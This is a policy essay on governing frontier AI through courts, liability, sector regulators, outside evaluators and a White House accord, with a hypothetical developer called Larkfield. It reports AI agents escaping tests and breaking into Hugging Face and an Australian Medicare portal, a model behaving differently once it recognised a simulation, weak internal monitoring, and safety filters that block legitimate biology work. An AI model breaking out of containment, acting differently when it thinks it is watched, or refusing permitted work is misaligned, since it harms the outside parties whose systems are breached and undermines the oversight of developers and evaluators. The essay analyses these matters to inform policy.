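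Earlier lawsuits are not encouraging. A 2023 suit asked a federal court to freeze access to OpenAI's products and their development until an independent council could approve their uses (Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*), but no freeze followed. Mondaq's *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping To Train AI* says another federal judge dismissed a complaint of nearly 200 pages in 2024, partly because it dwelt on policy grievances, such as a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The new plaintiffs have much better facts, since AI agents have now broken into real computers. Some judges also expect courts to become involved. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the chief judge of San Francisco's federal court has asked whether Congress's failure to legislate will leave courts "to figure out how we're going to do this".

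The companies will probably also argue that a freeze is a prior restraint on speech. Conway's ruling helps the nonprofits somewhat, but it left the question open and doesn't bind a California court. An order about training would be easier to defend than one about what a chatbot may say.

A judge who ruled for the nonprofits could order something narrower than a freeze, such as stronger isolation for agents in tests. That would match the incidents more closely, and a court could check compliance. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported the day after the filing that nothing had changed for users. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

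### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has made companies destroy algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. In one completed case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses.

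The FTC finalized its consent order with Everalbum in May 2021. The order required the company to delete the photos it should not have kept, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It also required Everalbum to get people's express consent before using their faces to develop facial recognition technology in the future.

*In re OpenAI* (2024), a complaint by the privacy group EPIC, asked the FTC to seek deletion from OpenAI too. No such order appears to have followed, and one against a frontier model would be much harder to get than the Everalbum order, which stopped a company from keeping the benefit of data it had misused. But Larkfield's model is dangerous because of its capabilities, and Larkfield may have trained it lawfully on published biology papers. The FTC would have to argue that releasing the model was itself unfair, which means showing that the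 release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A developer with millions of satisfied customers could cite many benefits.

Even if the problem lay in the training data, the offending material might be a tiny fraction of the total, and a judge may hesitate to destroy such an expensive model because of it. When Anthropic settled authors' claims over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. Everalbum consented to its order, whereas a frontier developer could afford to fight one for years. If the developer had published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve very little.

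The FTC doesn't seem eager to bind AI companies to safety decisions. In December 2025 it cancelled its consent order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. In July 2026 it proposed a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Whether liability makes companies careful

Supporters of liability argue that companies take precautions when they might have to pay for accidents, and that a company usually knows better than any official which precautions are cheap. AI companies seem to take this threat seriously. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, a news report from June 2026, quotes an analyst at a think tank funded partly by Anthropic and Alphabet, who says AI companies are concerned about product-liability suits. Character.AI's decision to restrict minors also came before any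 trial.

These payments may still be too small to deter companies. The two New Mexico awards total less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, although other states could win similar sums. Anthropic's copyright settlement pays authors about $3,000 a book, or 2% of the legal maximum. Writers who are suing separately call such sums "bargain-basement rates", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*.

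Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion, and its launch carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that would cost $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but Larkfield's expected liability is at most $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removes the danger would be well worth it for the public, but not for Larkfield's owners.

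Insurance could narrow that gap, because an insurer would charge more for a reckless launch. But in a securities filing of 10 November, cited in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Athrappully). Courts could also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that came close to disaster. The company would then still have the money to pay for the risk it took. This would suit an event like the Hugging Face attack, but it requires a victim to sue and a judge to accept evidence about what might have happened.

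Liability also works poorly when nobody can trace the harm. The public took months to learn that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, and a criminal using downloaded weights may leave no sign of which model helped. Florida claims that ChatGPT weakens teenagers' thinking, but the damage to each child may be too small or uncertain to justify an individual lawsuit. An attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone, which helps with the cost, but still has to prove what caused the harm.

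Lawsuits may also make companies less candid. Florida's motion quotes Altman's warnings to the UN Security Council. It also quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI director, that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The nonprofits' complaint similarly uses executives' predictions of disaster. Holding companies to what they say is fair, but it gives their lawyers a reason to advise them to say less.

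Liability is most useful for harms with an identifiable victim, a known product and a company that can pay, as in the Character.AI case.

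## Regulators that can stop a particular use

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take a company's driverless cars off the road in a day, while a lawsuit over a dangerous AI product usually takes years. The DMV decides who may run driverless cars on public roads but has no authority over AI in general. Medical, privacy and online-safety regulators also have strong powers in their own fields. These regulators' orders apply to whoever sells the product or runs the service, which may not be the company that trained the model.

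### The permits Cruise lost

A company needs a deployment permit before it can run driverless cars commercially in California. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had one when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

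On 24 October 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In the suspension order, the DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before its car dragged a pedestrian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). Cruise denied holding anything back.

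Cruise later admitted to a similar omission in a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. It had tried to play the full video for NHTSA on a call, but the part with the dragging didn't play. It sent the agency a copy the same day, but the report left out the dragging and Cruise never corrected it. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

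Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could easily afford that fine, but it could not run a driverless taxi business in California without permits. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other city too, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Citing misrepresentation helped the DMV because a human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could have argued for months about how much of the injury was its fault.

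### Waymo's freeway ban

California's DMV rewrote its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must usually test its cars for 50,000 miles on public roads and submit a safety case before it can get a permit. It needs approval again before it moves to a new area or type of road, or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Ordinary software updates are not among the listed changes that need approval, although they can change how every car in the fleet drives.

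An incident involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, soon tested the new rules. On 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's own safety committee stopped freeway driving the next day, and in June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the remedy was mainly a software update, which Waymo could install itself because it owned all the cars. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

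The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV acted before the construction-zone incidents had caused any injuries or collisions, according to Waymo.

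The DMV was also able to limit its remedy to freeways. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the freeway ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the fault. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no power (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

A company can ask for a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. The DMV's director or a member of the department's staff decides the outcome. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, though a company restricted by the DMV can usually keep operating part of its business while it waits.

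### How the FDA approves a medical use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including some software. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Whether a program counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose a disease.

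Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, through the De Novo route in April 2018. It was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The FDA could judge those figures because IDx-DR had one task, whereas no comparable pair of figures exists for a chatbot that people use for many purposes, including medical questions.

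A maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can get its future updates approved in advance:

1. The maker describes the changes it plans to make.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and introduce them.
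3. It assesses their effect on the device's benefits and risks.
4. The FDA reviews this plan along with the application to sell the device. If it authorises the device, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't fall. The company could not use that plan to make the software look for tumours. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still trigger a new application. California's frontier law largely leaves that judgment to the developer.

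### Recalls of medical AI

The maker of a faulty medical device usually starts the recall. It warns customers, then corrects the product or takes it back, while the FDA grades the danger and monitors the recall. In October 2025 DermaSensor began recalling a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, because the device might give incorrect results or delay a referral. The recall affected nine units, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025), and the FDA gave it the middle of three danger ratings.

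If a maker refuses to act, the FDA can order it to stop distributing a device that would probably cause serious harm or death. The maker can have a hearing within 10 days, after which the FDA can order a recall.

Selling a device without clearance is also a violation, even if it works well. In December 2025 Siemens began removing three programs from certain CT scanners because they had no 510(k) clearance, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026). The recall record doesn't make clear whether the programs used AI, but the same rule applies to medical software that does.

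Regulators can clear a device that has had little testing on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* (2025), a study of 950 AI devices, linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, MedTech Dive reported. A trial might often have found the faults that appeared within months, although an early recall is also partly a sign that someone was monitoring the device.

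### Orders to stop a service

European law lets data-protection authorities order a company to stop processing personal data. These authorities do not license chatbots, but such an order can shut down a chatbot service because the chatbot processes whatever its users type.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It found that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for training on people's personal data, had not properly informed them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the Garante set out what the company would have to change. OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It did not have to retrain the model, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

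DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order did not cover Italian companies running DeepSeek's models on their own computers. They could keep doing so without sending DeepSeek any data, because it had published the weights of its main models.

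Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X, where people had used the Grok chatbot to make and share sexualised images of real people. Ofcom can demand information from a company. If it finds a breach, it can require changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the service, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it.

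A regulator's power to stop one use of a model may not cover the same conduct in another app. X restricted Grok's image editing within days, before Ofcom had ordered anything. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another or search the web. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's standalone app, although the same model could produce them there.

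### What a defined use makes possible

These regulators' biggest advantage is that they know what counts as failure. A car should not enter a closed lane, whoever built it and however its software works. The European Commission can already ask for a model's weights, an inspection right as strong as any the DMV has, but it has no similarly clear test for whether a general-purpose model is safe enough.

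A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company. Waymo must satisfy the DMV before it returns to the freeway, and a device maker must satisfy the FDA before its first sale. Ofcom has no licence to withdraw, so it must build a case before it can act. The Garante has none either but acted within days, which suggests that an emergency power can achieve much of what a licence does if the regulator is willing to use it.

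Good records make these decisions easier. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV can compare incidents with the distance driven, demand video and software versions, and suspend a company that doesn't respond. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must normally send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

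Records of harm from medical AI are less reliable. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports don't establish causes, and their number may have risen because surgeons used the system more. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency, which has lost key staff, is struggling to keep up with AI devices.

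This kind of regulation is well suited to frequent, small failures. The DMV learned about Waymo's weakness from repeated mistakes that, according to Waymo, injured nobody. An AI-assisted epidemic might come without such warnings, so a permit system for frontier models would have to take near misses into account, such as agents escaping from tests.

### Faults the deployer cannot reach

Cruise, Waymo and OpenAI all controlled the software that the regulator objected to, and X belongs to the same group as Grok's developer, xAI. Each could therefore change its own system, which many deployers can't do.

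Suppose a small company sells hospitals an assistant, built on Larkfield's model, that decides which patients a doctor should see first. Larkfield updates the model, and the assistant starts to underrate the urgency of chest pain. The FDA can make the company correct or recall the assistant. The company can rewrite its instructions to the model, add a filter or switch to another supplier, but it can't retrain Larkfield's model or examine the training data to find out what went wrong. If Larkfield has retired the old version, the company can't go back to it.

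The FDA recognised this problem in its August discussion paper but kept the responsibility with the device maker. The maker must evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, according to Covington (2026). The agency asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

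The FDA also suggested that developers could give it confidential information about a model, which device makers could then cite in their applications. This might include training data, known failures in healthcare and promises to announce updates. Submitting it would be voluntary, and the FDA observed that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A submission would not count as approval of the model, and device makers would still have to prove their products safe, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. The FDA has only put these ideas out for comment, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says some of the proposed controls on devices already on sale may need new legal powers.

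Device makers could instead ask for contracts that guarantee notice of updates and continued access to an older version. A large hospital supplier might get those terms, but a start-up probably wouldn't. A law could require such terms, though it would need an exception for emergencies. If Larkfield discovered that the old version could help someone make a virus, it ought to withdraw that version immediately, even if doing so stopped the hospital assistant from working.

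### Models that no sector regulator covers

The same fault in Larkfield's model could affect a bank's loan adviser and a school's tutoring program. A financial regulator might hear about the first and an education department about the second, and each might order a fix only for the product it oversees, without learning of the other. The European Commission can deal with the developer, but the US has no equivalent body.

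None of the regulators in this section could easily have stopped Larkfield's original launch. Its chatbot does not drive a car, and Larkfield does not sell it to diagnose or treat anyone. Ofcom's powers might not cover a private conversation between a novice and a chatbot. If Larkfield offered the chatbot in Italy, the Garante could close it there over how Larkfield handled personal data. But Larkfield could then restore it as OpenAI did, by publishing a better privacy notice and adding an age check, without changing what it can tell users about viruses.

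## What goes wrong when companies hold effective control

Since few authorities can act before a launch, the developer usually decides alone whether its model is safe enough. It may decide well, as OpenAI probably did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But it loses money by waiting, and competitors may launch while it holds back. It also controls most of the evidence, and some of the worst risks arise inside the company, where nobody else can see them.

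### Commercial pressure on the person who decides

The executive who can stop a launch is usually also responsible for the company's revenue. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference.

Such pressure probably skews companies' judgments more than it makes them openly reckless. In the test that OpenAI reported before release, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the security systems around it. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were different, and Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so both results can be true. But how safe a model appears depends on the choice of test, and the company that wants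 to sell the model chooses most of the tests.

Companies can respond to criticism by pointing to the sacrifices they have made. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Amodei did so at length after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic's record. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own models to biologists as more permissive.

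A company indifferent to safety would have avoided those costs. But Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can treat almost any commercial success as a safety measure, which makes it hard to notice when commercial success conflicts with safety. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

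### Who knew about the 2026 intrusions

OpenAI had early warnings of the July attack on Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the managers who handled a server crash in early July did not grasp any of this, and staff restarted the evaluations after repairing the server.

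Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI's rules on who could halt a run were apparently unclear, since it promised in August to write clearer ones. In its first public statement, the company described the stronger of the two models involved as "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and outsiders could not check either description.

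The Australian case took much longer to become public. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
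|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June, local time |
| OpenAI identified the intrusion | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim learned of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI's own reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying public disclosure makes some sense, because publishing a flaw before the owner has fixed it helps attackers, but that doesn't justify OpenAI's delay in telling the owner.

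The Australian government was also slow. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email in a routine inbox, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Officials had no power to stop OpenAI's tests in any case. A task force is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

Customers can protect themselves to some extent through contracts. Spencer Fane advises businesses to require developers to tell them when a model escapes from a test. These contracts would not help a non-customer whose website an agent breaks into.

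Developers disclose a good deal that no law requires them to. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, and it notified everyone affected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company eventually searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

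Even so, Anthropic had missed one of those cases, from January, for about seven months. It found the records only while gathering material to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped the company discover its own mistake. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, but a company that discloses an incident evidently still gets to explain it to lawmakers first.

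### Internal use that no outsider sees

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through use by customers. Yet outsiders see less of this internal use than of customers' use.

The models that attacked Hugging Face had fewer safeguards than ChatGPT has, because OpenAI was trying to measure the most the models could do. But OpenAI had also not run its usual monitoring on these evaluations. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved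 its monitors with hindsight.

Anthropic has also had lapses. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report disclosed an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Nobody outside the company would probably have known about it otherwise.

Outsiders can examine internal use when companies let them. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents working inside the companies. But periodic inspections can easily miss incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single month, which ended about ten weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission.

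Lawmakers have been slow to close the gap. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a structured test, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that their bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Companies have to run a model internally to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule requiring approval before any internal use would block the tests that regulators rely on. It would make more sense to require companies to isolate and monitor the model during those tests, and to report promptly when either safeguard fails.

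### Rivals who need not show the same restraint

Suppose Larkfield needs three months to fix its filters, and a competitor has a model with the same weakness. If Larkfield waits and the competitor launches, the public faces the danger anyway and Larkfield loses customers.

Whether two rival companies could solve this with a voluntary pact to delay their launches depends on what each one wants. If both would rather wait together than launch together, and neither would gain by launching alone, each needs only reliable evidence that the other is waiting. If each would do best by launching alone, the pact also needs a penalty for launching early. An agreement between rivals to delay their products may also raise problems under competition law.

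Real developers send mixed signals about which situation they are in. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said instead that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. This is good advice for any one company, but it doesn't stop a competitor from releasing an unsafe product that it wrongly believes is safe.

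Jackson expects companies that are behind, such as Google and Meta, to push through safety concerns to catch up, but gives no example of either doing so. Some employees are worried enough to want the government to step in. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading laboratories.

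Amodei responds that a careful leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing competitors that responsible development is possible. Some evidence supports this. Soon after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would give them similar access. But competitors will most readily copy measures that lose them few sales, and a long delay loses many. Some safety frameworks also explicitly let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does.

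### Who hires, pays and can dismiss an evaluator

Outside evaluators are the usual remedy for the lack of information, but the company often chooses them, pays them and controls what they see. On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place "embedded evaluators" inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about deployment and question staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This access could reveal far more about internal use than a test before release. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

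Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not:

- belong to a frontier developer or answer to one as its governing body;
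- do other significant business with frontier developers;
- accept payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second test. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An Accenture team that embarrassed Anthropic would risk that business as well as its fee. As the client, Anthropic could presumably also end the contract or decline to renew it. Illinois's auditors will face a similar temptation to avoid embarrassing the companies they audit.

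METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee, but a developer can still refuse it future access. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A regulator could deal with most of these problems by choosing the evaluator itself, paying for the work with a levy on all large developers, and requiring that the evaluator not be dismissed without the regulator's consent.

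### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

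Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low risk that depends mainly on limited capabilities offers little reassurance, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

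Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But if so, the public needs someone it trusts to read them.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so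 and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic used its right to redact METR's accompanying study of how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can see those conclusions and know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing that threshold can oblige the company to delay, but Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed.

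### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to the Safety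 and Security Committee, the three researchers warned that their dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it also uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. In the statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

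OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to know who is right. A company needs confidentiality rules, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Whatever the three did, an employee with something awkward to tell an evaluator now has a reason to keep quiet. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and METR is neither. A written agreement on what staff may share with an evaluator would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

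David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that the companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the problem went deeper than specific rules or laws, to their culture. Culture matters a great deal when so much depends on an employee choosing to report something. A regulator can't order a company to have a good culture, but it can forbid retaliation against employees who report.

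### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The one-page document sets out four layers of control, which NDTV Profit (2026) describes:

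1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike many laws, the accord covers training as well as release. But three of its four layers are inside the company, and it gives no outsider the power to stop anything. It sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, and that the companies had already taken or promised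 some of its steps.

Endorsing outside auditors was still a change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the work. This was partly because of the groups' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If officials influence the choice of auditors, a company might face pressure to pick one for its politics.

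Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to leave room for innovation, including in safety. That is a fair defence of its flexibility, but the developers could have stayed flexible about methods and still accepted a penalty for having no auditor.

The promises could become binding in other ways. If a signatory wrote them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's Attorney General could enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misled customers about its audits, and Tom's Guide reports that the agency has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. The accord also says that putting the four steps into law "may make sense".

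### How companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on promises of this kind concerns the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the Biden White House in July 2023. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures.

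The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and, perhaps sensibly, said nothing about it. But customers and officials can't rely on a promise if they can't tell whether the company has kept it. The 2026 accord might do better on this point, because an auditor could inspect security measures that a company has good reason not to publish. That would depend on the auditor being free to report a failure.

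### Whether a private company should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The people a dangerous model might hurt have not agreed to the risk, and they cannot vote out the executive who takes it. This objection would hold even if every chief executive were conscientious, because good judgment does not give anyone the right to risk strangers' lives.

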